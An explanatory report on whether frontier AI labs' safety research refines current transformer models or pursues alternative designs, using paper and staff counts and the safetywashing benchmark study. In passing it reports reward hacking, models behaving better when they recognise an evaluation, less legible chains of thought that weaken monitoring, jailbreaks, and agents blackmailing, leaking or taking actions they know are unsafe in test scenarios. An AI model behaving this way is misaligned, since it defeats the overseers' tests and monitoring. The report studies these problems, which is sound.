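# Safety research inside frontier AI labs: refining today's large models or pursuing alternative designs

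## What would count as an alternative to today's large models?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general AI models. They also employ many of the researchers who work on AI safety. Because the same companies build the models and study their dangers, it matters whether their safety researchers study only the kind of model their employer already sells or also look for other kinds of system that would be safer from the start. Whether they do the latter depends largely on what counts as a different kind of system, and deciding that requires knowing how labs make today's models.

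### How a lab builds a frontier model

Nearly all current large language models use one neural network design, the transformer. A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each of its many layers, it updates its representation of every token by mixing in information from the tokens before it, and the weights determine how much each earlier token counts. It then outputs a probability for each possible next token.

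In pretraining, engineers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next at each position. They track the loss, which is the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. If p were one half everywhere, the loss would be about 0.69; if it were one quarter, about 1.39. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 2 and 4 in these examples, as if the network were guessing among two or four equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

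Post-training comes next, and most of it is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on human raters' preferences. For coding tasks, they can be based on whether a program passes its tests. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Safety work and product work are hard to tell apart partly because the same stage of training makes models both useful and well behaved.

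Both stages consume computing power, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOPs as the threshold for a frontier model. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, argues in a December 2026 essay that the recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress rather than from buying more chips. He writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, according to a Chinese news report on the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the one large training run.

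The research group Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, defines "algorithmic progress" as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data, and concedes that the name is a bit of a misnomer. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that this compute falls about sixfold each year, so a result that needed 6 × 10^25 operations one year would need about 10^25 the next. Better data may account for more of this fall than better network design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Their largest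 runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the legal threshold, so the split at a frontier lab could well be different.

Post-training has also greatly improved capabilities while pretraining barely changed. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their pretraining losses lie between 0.902 and 0.904, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan was arguing against an OpenAI proposal to base a shared speed limit on pretraining loss, so he had a reason to choose striking cases, but the numbers are hard to explain any other way. Pretraining is still improving too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation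 group METR, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

The dominant recipe is to pretrain a transformer on very large amounts of data and then shape it by further training, with more computing power and better methods at each generation. Because the methods change all the time, a model has to differ in more than size, cost or clever training to count as an alternative.

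### Safety research and why companies do it

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) defines safe AI development as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This is broader than alignment, which concerns whether a system acts as its developer intends, because an obedient model could still help someone build a weapon. The definition covers training methods, tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, which tries to explain what a network computes by examining its inner workings. It excludes work such as protecting model weights from theft.

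Companies have several reasons to pay for this work. Delaney and colleagues point to reputation, since customers and skilled staff prefer a firm that looks careful, and regulation, since complying with some rules will require technical work. They also note that some safety methods make a better product. Conviction plays a part as well. All three companies in their study began with reducing large-scale AI risk as an important motive, but Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis because they could not tell how values would affect which research a company chose. Companies also have the models, so a researcher who wants to know how the strongest system behaves halfway through training more or less has to work where it is trained.

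Reputation, regulation and usefulness all concern the products a company has on the market, so none of these reasons favours a different kind of system as such. This is a reason to expect company safety research to stay close to today's recipe, but it is not evidence that it does.

### Five steps away from the recipe

Safety projects can be put in order by how much of the recipe they would change.

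| Step | What changes | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in the model; researchers test or monitor it | An automated audit that scores a finished model for misaligned behaviour | Refinement |
| 2 | Post-training | Constitutional AI | Refinement |
| 3 | Pretraining data or training objective | Removing texts on biological weapons before pretraining | Disputed |
| 4 | Network architecture | A network with so few connections that researchers can trace them | Disputed |
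| 5 | The system's purpose, or the source of its safety guarantee | A predictor with no goals of its own | Alternative design |

Refinement means safety research that takes the dominant recipe as given and tests, monitors or adjusts the models it produces. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic ran the audit in the table on four Claude models that had gone through the same post-training process, and that misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this result preliminary, partly because the largest model also scored highest on awareness that it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards, which weakens any safety case that relies on checking a finished model.

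In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a model judges outputs against a written list of principles, replacing much of the work of human raters. This changes what the scores reward without changing the network's architecture or pretraining. Most methods derived from RLHF do the same. They share a problem, which is that reinforcement learning optimizes strongly for whatever the score measures. According to Kaplan, a flaw in the rewards of even one of Anthropic's thousands of training environments can make a model more misaligned and more inclined to chase the score.

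Changes to pretraining act earlier than post-training. A model that never trained on instructions for making a pathogen cannot be talked into reciting them, whereas post-training leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to withhold it. Yet a lab can filter its data and still use a transformer, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning afterwards, so people reasonably disagree about whether the result is a new design or the same design with cleaner data. The same disagreement applies to a network with sparse connections, which may be far easier to inspect but may still be a transformer doing the usual job.

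An alternative design differs from today's large models in its architecture, its training aim or the source of its safety guarantee. The clearest cases differ in training aim or in the source of the guarantee. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would be trained to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. Under Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals, a system's outputs would come with a checkable proof or bound on the risk of harm.

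People often use "safety by design" as if it meant the same thing as an alternative design. The term means making a system safe through how it is built, rather than relying mainly on testing afterwards. Delaney and colleagues define it more narrowly, as novel ways of building intrinsically safe systems, for instance with formal proofs about their behaviour. Under the looser definition, data filtering in an otherwise ordinary model would count as a modest form of safety by design. A lab can therefore truthfully say that it builds safety in from the start while still building its models in the standard way.

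### Two hard cases

Suppose a team pretrains a standard transformer on a large body of text, then gives it some unusual further training to produce a predictor that has no goals and takes no actions. The system is built almost the same way as today's large models, but no design under consideration differs more in purpose from a commercial AI agent, which takes actions in pursuit of goals.

Purpose seems the better guide here, because the case for the predictor's safety rests on its having no goals and would be the same with a different network underneath. Every lab already has a predictor, since pretraining produces one, but nobody regards it as an alternative design. A pretrained model predicts what people would write, including people who are lying or scheming, whereas the proposed kind of predictor would be built to predict what is true. If someone wraps that predictor in a program that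 asks which action would best achieve some end and then carries it out, the combined system is an agent. The whole system as people run it, including any wrapper, is therefore what belongs at step 5.

A new architecture that nobody built for safety poses the opposite difficulty. The transformer was an example when it replaced the LSTM, an older network that processed text one token at a time while keeping a running memory. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* dates that replacement to 2017–2018 and describes the gain as huge, and larger still at larger scale. The switch counts as a step 4 change in the table, but its purpose was performance. Text diffusion, in which a model produces a passage by repeatedly cleaning up a noisy draft, is a more recent example, and its appeal is mostly speed.

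Such changes can still affect safety, sometimes for the worse. Much current monitoring depends on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. As OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen, its models have become able to do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and the company has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is somewhat less legible than before. Kaplan concedes both points. An architecture that hid still more of the reasoning would depart further from the recipe and be harder to monitor. A project therefore needs more than novelty to count as a safer alternative, and its safety argument has to rest on the part that is new.

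### Where the line falls

The share of a lab's safety work that goes to alternatives depends heavily on what counts as one. A hypothetical lab has a hundred safety projects: sixty that test or monitor finished models, thirty on post-training, six on pretraining, three on architecture and one on a system with a different purpose. If changes to pretraining, architecture and purpose all count, 10% of the lab's safety projects are alternatives. The share falls to 4% if only architecture and purpose count, and to 1% if only a different purpose does. Suppose the lab's product teams also have forty projects on new architectures. Including these because a new architecture sounds like an alternative would raise the broadest count from ten to fifty, though none of the forty has a safety aim.

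What counts as an alternative also changes over time. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues note, and it is now an ordinary part of how labs make a chatbot. A method that looks like an alternative today may be standard practice in three years, so counts of alternatives made in 2022 and 2026 may use different baselines.

The best boundary depends on the reader's purpose. Delaney and colleagues wrote partly for funders, who waste money if they duplicate what companies already do and might prefer to fund different approaches. These funders should care whether two approaches would fail for the same reason. Audits and post-training can both fail if a model has learned to behave well only when it recognises a test. A data filter fails in other ways, for instance when a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt, so it adds some variety even though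 the model is otherwise conventional. Someone who thinks that goal-directed systems of this kind will become uncontrollable however well their makers tune them will not value that variety and will count only step 5. A fair count has to show pretraining and architecture work separately, because the two readers need different percentages.

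## What do counts of published research show?

Delaney and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed count of the labs' safety papers by topic. They collected the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put two in a category for systems built on different principles. Later counts cover many more papers, but their categories fit the question less well, so the 2024 study is still the baseline.

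### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues first chose eleven topic categories, drawing on seven earlier research agendas and surveys and consulting experts. They then searched the companies' websites by hand and ran a program over a large preprint server to find papers with a safety term in the title and a first author who listed one of the three companies as an affiliation. They read each title and abstract, compared their judgement with a language model's, and gave every paper the one category that fitted it best.

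The first version of the study included 61 papers. According to Delaney and colleagues, a coding error had left out some relevant papers, and they finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024.

| Category | What the work tries to do | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Improve on RLHF, for instance with AI raters | 21 | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a network's computations in human terms | 17 | 19 |
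| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on strange or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 7 | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain resources or control | 3 | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get a system to report what it believes | 2 | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find a safer basis than deep learning | 2 | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 0 | 2 |
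| Model organisms of misalignment | Build misbehaving models on purpose, to study them | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 61 | 80 |

The four largest categories hold 69 of the 80 papers (86%), compared with 53 of 61 (87%) in the first version. The correction added 19 papers, ten in human feedback and none in safety by design. These missed papers were much like the rest, which is mildly reassuring.

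The text of the corrected study still credits Anthropic with "12 out of the 17" interpretability papers, but 17 was the first version's total and the category now has 19. Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of those 19, so most of the papers in the second-largest category came from one company.

Two of the 80 papers, or 2.5%, belong to safety by design, but the margin of error is wide. If each paper a lab publishes has some fixed chance of belonging to that category, the 95% interval for that chance is 0.3% to 8.7%. Moving one paper into or out of the category would change the share to 3.8% or 1.3%. If the sorting is right, the data do rule out anything like parity, because even the top of the interval is well below the share of interpretability alone.

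### The two papers on safety by design

Delaney and colleagues use "safety by design" narrowly, to mean only alternatives to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies every current large model. Their three examples are Guaranteed Safe AI; agent foundations, which tries to give exact mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency and optimisation; and whole brain emulation, which would copy the workings of a human brain closely enough to produce intelligence.

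This definition excludes some work that departs from the dominant recipe. A paper on a sparsely connected network would count as interpretability, since such a network is still deep learning. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to do what a person wants while staying uncertain about what that is. This changes the aim of training, but Delaney and colleagues discuss it under power-seeking. A reader with a looser definition would therefore find more than two alternatives among the 80 papers. Counting every paper outside the four largest categories would give 11, or 14%, but that would include work such as removing dangerous knowledge from an ordinary model.

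Oscar Delaney identified one of the two papers as *Discovering Agents* in the comments under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post named after the institute that published the study. The DeepMind paper defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

The other is very probably *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. Delaney and colleagues cite it in their account of safety by design, and it was published within the period they cover. The paper deals with agents that could earn more reward by manipulating a part of the world they ought to leave alone, which it calls "delicate". An ordinary agent picks the action *a* that gives the highest expected reward *R*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *Z*(*a*) is the delicate state that results from the action. The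 proposed agent gets no credit for reward it gains by changing *Z*. One way to write this is *R*(*a*, *Z*(*a*₀)), with the delicate state held at the value it would have had under some default action *a*₀.

Suppose a news app can show neutral or inflammatory articles, and the delicate state is its readers' political opinions. Neutral articles earn 5 points because people enjoy them, and they don't change opinions. Inflammatory articles earn 3 points directly and another 4 by making readers angrier and more eager for similar articles. Ordinary training counts all 7 points and so favours the inflammatory articles. Path-specific training leaves out the 4 points that come from changing readers' opinions, so it favours the neutral ones. The agent could still shift opinions as a side effect, but it would not be rewarded for doing so. The method depends on somebody knowing in advance which parts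 of the world are delicate and how the agent's actions affect them.

The first paper supplies a definition and the second a training objective that engineers could give to a neural network, so neither builds a replacement for deep learning. Under the category's strict wording, the 80 papers may contain no alternative systems. If the category also includes new training objectives, some of the power-seeking papers might belong in it too.

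### What the count misses

Companies do not publish all their safety work. Delaney and colleagues note that a competitor could use it to improve a product, a foreign government could exploit it, or the researchers may not want to write a paper. They think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because attackers could learn from it how to defeat a safeguard. If most of the unpublished work is of this practical kind, the true share of research on alternative designs is lower than 2.5%. But a lab with a promising new design would also have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

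The search also missed some work that companies had published. It found no papers on multi-agent safety, although DeepMind had released Melting Pot, a set of scenarios for testing how AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues explain that some of the relevant papers had a first author from elsewhere, some had no link on DeepMind's website, and some had titles, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", that contained none of the search terms. The search could have missed an unusual design with an unusual name in the same way.

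Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post that the study missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a looser definition, and two blog posts that he thought comparable to an Anthropic update the study had included. He also found doubtful labels in the project's public files. Delaney replied that GPT-4o had produced those labels and that the team had reviewed them and changed them where necessary. He accepted that the search had limits but declined to add the papers because that would treat the companies inconsistently. Adding all seven of Conmy's items would raise interpretability to 26 of 87 items and lower safety by design to 2.3%. His objection has very little effect on the comparison between refinement and alternatives, though it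 matters a great deal for comparing Anthropic with DeepMind.

Counting papers also gives equal weight to one that could take two people a month and one that could take thirty people a year. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the forum post, calls the method crude because it ignores the papers' quality. A plan to have safety researchers score the labs' papers for quality never went ahead because its organiser expected to struggle to find scorers.

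The share of a lab's publications that concern safety also depends on how much other work the lab publishes. One count covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, with data up to 2025. A language model judged from each title whether the item concerned safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, although the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. Readers soon pointed out that the trend could mislead, because Anthropic puts much of its alignment work on a separate website that the count did not cover. DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science, which makes its safety share look small, and all three companies keep most of their research on improving language models private.

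Selective publication alone can produce almost any figure for safety's share of a lab's papers. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 20 of them on safety, and each produces one result a year. If the lab publishes all the safety results and a quarter of the other 80, half of its publications concern safety, though only a fifth of its researchers work on it. If it later publishes half of the other results, safety's share falls to a third, even though the same people are doing the same work. Such counts also don't show whether the safety work refines today's models or does something else.

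### Counting people

Staff numbers avoid part of this difficulty because they can include people on teams that publish nothing. A yearly survey of technical safety research gives staff estimates for the twelve months to the end of November 2025, along with lists of notable papers and posts.

| Line of work | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Over 500 | 18 |
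| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | 2 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | 6 |

Iterative alignment means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, mostly in post-training, and is the everyday work of the labs' post-training teams. The 18 research outputs counted under it cover adjustments during and after pretraining. Brain-like AGI safety aims to work out which brain circuits produce social and moral instincts, so that engineers could build something similar into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

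More than 500 people work on iterative alignment, at least four times as many as the 12 to 115 who work on the three alternatives combined. The outputs are much closer, with 18 for iterative alignment and 13 for the alternatives. Small theoretical groups write up most of what they do, while a large post-training team puts most of its effort into a model. If the same holds inside the labs, a count of papers exaggerates the share of effort that goes to alternatives.

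These estimates are rough. The people who made the survey say they are specialists in almost none of the topics and spent about two hours on each entry. A researcher from one listed group reported that the links under its entry were correct but the titles did not exist, and suspected that a language model had written them. The figure of over 500 people, which the survey qualifies with "in some sense", is also generous as a count of safety researchers, since post-training serves the product as well. If only one in five of them worked mainly on safety, that would leave about 100, which is within the range for the three alternatives combined.

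### Do researchers outside the labs choose differently?

A company's researchers might study current models because the company sells them. If that were the only reason, researchers elsewhere should spread their work more widely. Two larger counts allow a partial check.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (the three labs plus Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. After a keyword filter and a check by a language model, 1,178 remained as work on safety and reliability, 795 with university authors and 383 with company authors. That comes to about 12% of the universities' papers and 15% of the companies'. (The row for all papers in their main table leaves out the safety papers, so dividing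 one row by the other gives shares that are too high.)

They then had a language model sort the 1,178 papers into eight categories. Company research concentrated increasingly on alignment and testing, while ethics and bias had become mainly a university subject. On misinformation, universities had 53 papers and companies had 8, counting each paper by its share of authors. Academics do make different choices, then, but the data can show only differences in which harms of current models people study. The search kept only papers whose title or abstract contained terms such as "language model", "transformer" or "foundation model", so it would rarely have included work on a system built on other principles, and none of the eight categories would have suited such work. Strauss and colleagues were interested in what happens after companies release their products, and their count is better suited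 to that question than to comparing research on current models with research on alternative designs.

The most recent count, from July 2026, has no such filter. It covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 onwards. NeurIPS 2026 is not included because it had not yet taken place. A language model read every title and abstract and marked 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. Interpretability had the most papers, with 657, followed by alignment training with 457. Agent foundations, the only topic close to an alternative design, had 27.

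The topics do not exactly match those of Delaney and colleagues. For a rough comparison, alignment training and scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems on tasks they cannot easily judge) can be counted as human feedback, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) can be grouped with robustness.

| Topic | Three labs, 2022–2024 (80 papers) | Three conferences, 2019–2026 (2,328 papers) |
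|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 11% | 2% |
| Alternatives to deep learning, or the nearest topic | 2.5% | 1.2% |

The mix of topics differs, with the labs running far more tests for dangerous abilities and the conferences accepting far more work on attacks and defences. But the top four rows account for 82% of the conference papers and 86% of the labs' papers, and the bottom row accounts for very few of either.

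Few of the conference papers came from the labs. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which makes at most 232 papers, or about a tenth of the total. These counts are probably somewhat low, because the search for affiliations read only the first page of each paper and the full text of some papers was missing. If none of those 232 concerned agent foundations, removing them all would raise that topic's share from 1.2% to 1.3%. Researchers outside the labs also work overwhelmingly on current models, so lab employment alone cannot explain why the labs' researchers do.

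The comparison has weak points. Machine-learning conferences favour papers with experiments, and people who work on the mathematics of agency often publish on forums or in other fields' journals. Formal proofs about a system's behaviour, a central part of Guaranteed Safe AI, are not one of the 17 topics, so some of that work may be counted under others. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, warns that its measurements of AI safety research are imprecise because the field has no objective definition. With different instructions, the classifier could have counted 15 or 60 papers on agent foundations instead of 27, but even 60 would be only 2.6% of the total.

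The labs are also involved in research by people they do not employ. Lab staff mentor outside researchers and join their papers. DeepMind, for example, led only 42 of the 107 papers on which it had an author. Academics also need trained networks to experiment on, and nearly all the ones they can get are transformers that companies trained and released. Some outside research may follow the labs' lead even though the labs do not employ the researchers.

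The field's growth also points to a more ordinary cause. In 2019, five of the nine conference papers on safety had a link to a safety organisation or a funder of safety research, compared with 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available in 2026. Most newcomers seem to be ordinary machine-learning researchers, who already knew how to train and test neural networks.

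## Does labs' safety research make their existing models better products?

Counts of published papers support the claim that labs' safety researchers study their companies' existing models, but a count of topics can't establish whether the research makes those models more useful or capable. A team could spend a year explaining how a finished model does addition without changing the product. A filter that blocks dangerous questions is also designed for an existing model, but it makes the product slightly worse for customers. RLHF, which belongs to the largest category in the 2024 count, is the main example of safety research that made a model both safer and easier to sell.

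### RLHF from robots to chatbots

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of the method together in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Reinforcement learning worked well when someone could write down the reward, such as the score in a video game, but most tasks have no such score. Nobody knows, for example, how to write a formula that judges a scrambled egg from a robot's sensor readings. A rough formula will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted, and the paper linked this problem to the concern that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values. The work therefore had a safety motive from the start, along with the hope of making reinforcement learning work on many more tasks.

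In their method, a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, assigns the clips total rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂ and predicts that the person will pick the first with probability exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)). For totals of 2 and 1, this probability is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices. Meanwhile, the system is trained to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. About an hour of human comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers had no ready-made reward.

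Five years later OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly with the reward model, and named the result InstructGPT.

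Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which is about 135 times larger. A company that can satisfy its customers with a much smaller model saves money on every answer. InstructGPT also did better on some safety measures. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

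The training also made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance in exchange for better-aligned behaviour. They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some ordinary next-token training into the last step, and raters liked the result just as much. ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, followed in late 2022.

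### Why one method served both purposes

Pretraining produces a network that can do many things but does not reliably do them on request. Given a question, it may continue with five more, because some web pages are lists of questions. Safety researchers can treat this as a small case of misalignment, since the training objective (predict the next token) differs from what the developer wants (follow the instruction helpfully and safely). Correcting the mismatch also fixes a product defect for customers.

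A rater comparing answers may prefer one because it is more useful, more accurate or less offensive. The reward model combines these reasons into a single score, with no separate score for safety, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise it. When the same behaviour is both useful and safe, such as keeping a summary faithful to its source document, both qualities improve. When usefulness and safety conflict, the outcome depends on what the company told its raters to prefer.

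When raters cannot tell which answer is correct, they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, so training can reward answers that only look right. Customers may not notice the errors either, at least for a while, which leaves the company little commercial reason to fix them. This is roughly where the interests of safety researchers and product teams diverge, even though both groups use the same method.

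### Safetywashing

RLHF improved safety and usefulness together. A lab can also report better safety scores just by making its model more capable, without doing any particular safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as a name for presenting capability gains as safety progress, and tests how often existing benchmarks allow it.

The researchers compiled the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each test to have the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more because its scores varied more. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, and took each model's value on that combination as its capability score. This score captured about 71% of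 the variation among the chat models.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. If no models tie, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from +1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

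| Model (invented) | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 35 | 80 |
| B | −1 | 48 | 85 |
| C | 0 | 44 | 60 |
| D | 1 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 3 | 71 | 55 |

The models rank almost the same on truthfulness as on capability, with only B and C swapped. Each of those two has a rank difference of 1, so Σ*d*² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance (how well a model withstands prompts written to get around its safeguards), the rank differences are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 4, so Σ*d*² = 36 and the correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. If a company replaced model C with model E and announced that truthfulness had risen from 44 to 71, the gain in capability could explain the whole improvement.

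Ren and colleagues found real benchmarks of both kinds.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Confidence matches accuracy | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite them | −31% |
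| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves better in text-based adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested mostly track general capability. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics or truth tended to rise with capability, while scores on several tests of how it behaves fell. The figure for biosecurity is negative almost by definition, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point with GPT-5, which can count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can help with things GPT-2 could not do.

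How closely a safety measure tracks accuracy depends as much on the statistic as on the topic. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When it is measured as calibration error, its correlation with accuracy is 20%. When it is measured with the Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, the correlation is 95.5%. A team could therefore choose a measure on which a bigger model looks better calibrated.

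The MT-Bench result is the most awkward one for labs' safety research. Work on human feedback aims to produce answers that people prefer, and the standard tests of those answers, such as MT-Bench, behave much like tests of capability. When different models are compared, a better score could come from good alignment work or from a larger training budget. Comparing a method's effect on one fixed model would avoid the problem, but Ren and colleagues report that researchers tend to stop doing this once a benchmark becomes popular. Their correlations also measure how safety scores change as models become more capable, not how much capability a given piece of safety research adds. The paper is therefore better evidence that capability gains are mislabelled as safety progress than that safety research speeds up AI.

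### Later tests of the safetywashing result

The closest later check, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and different benchmarks. It ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through four safety benchmarks for AI agents, and measured capability with two knowledge tests. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and only +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. Adding more models, for a total of about 40, moved the last two correlations to −0.16 and +0.34, but the uncertainty was too wide for either change to be clear.

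This agrees with Ren and colleagues that not every kind of safety improves with capability. It also casts doubt on treating any single correlation as a fixed property of a benchmark. Ren and colleagues found that jailbreak resistance fell with capability, but the newer models do not show this. Wang and colleagues had found a strong trade-off between two safety tests across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared across 18 (+0.02).

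Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one company to another. They rightly decline to draw a causal conclusion, since companies differ in many ways. But the finding is what one would expect if a company's training choices affected safety separately from capability, and if they do, safety work is not just capability work.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several independent benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In several of these benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, which fits the gap between ethical knowledge and behaviour in the 2024 results.

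### Safety work that costs usefulness

Some safety research makes the product worse, according to the labs' own figures. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check a user's prompt and the chatbot's answer, and stop the exchange if either breaks a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

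Anthropic then worked on reducing the overhead of its classifiers. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing power of the new version at about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. In the new design, lightweight classifiers screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to classifiers that need more computing power. This research improved the product, but mainly by removing overhead that earlier safety research had added. OpenAI still has overhead of this kind. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for language models, cites OpenAI's statement that monitoring GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools takes significant computing power.

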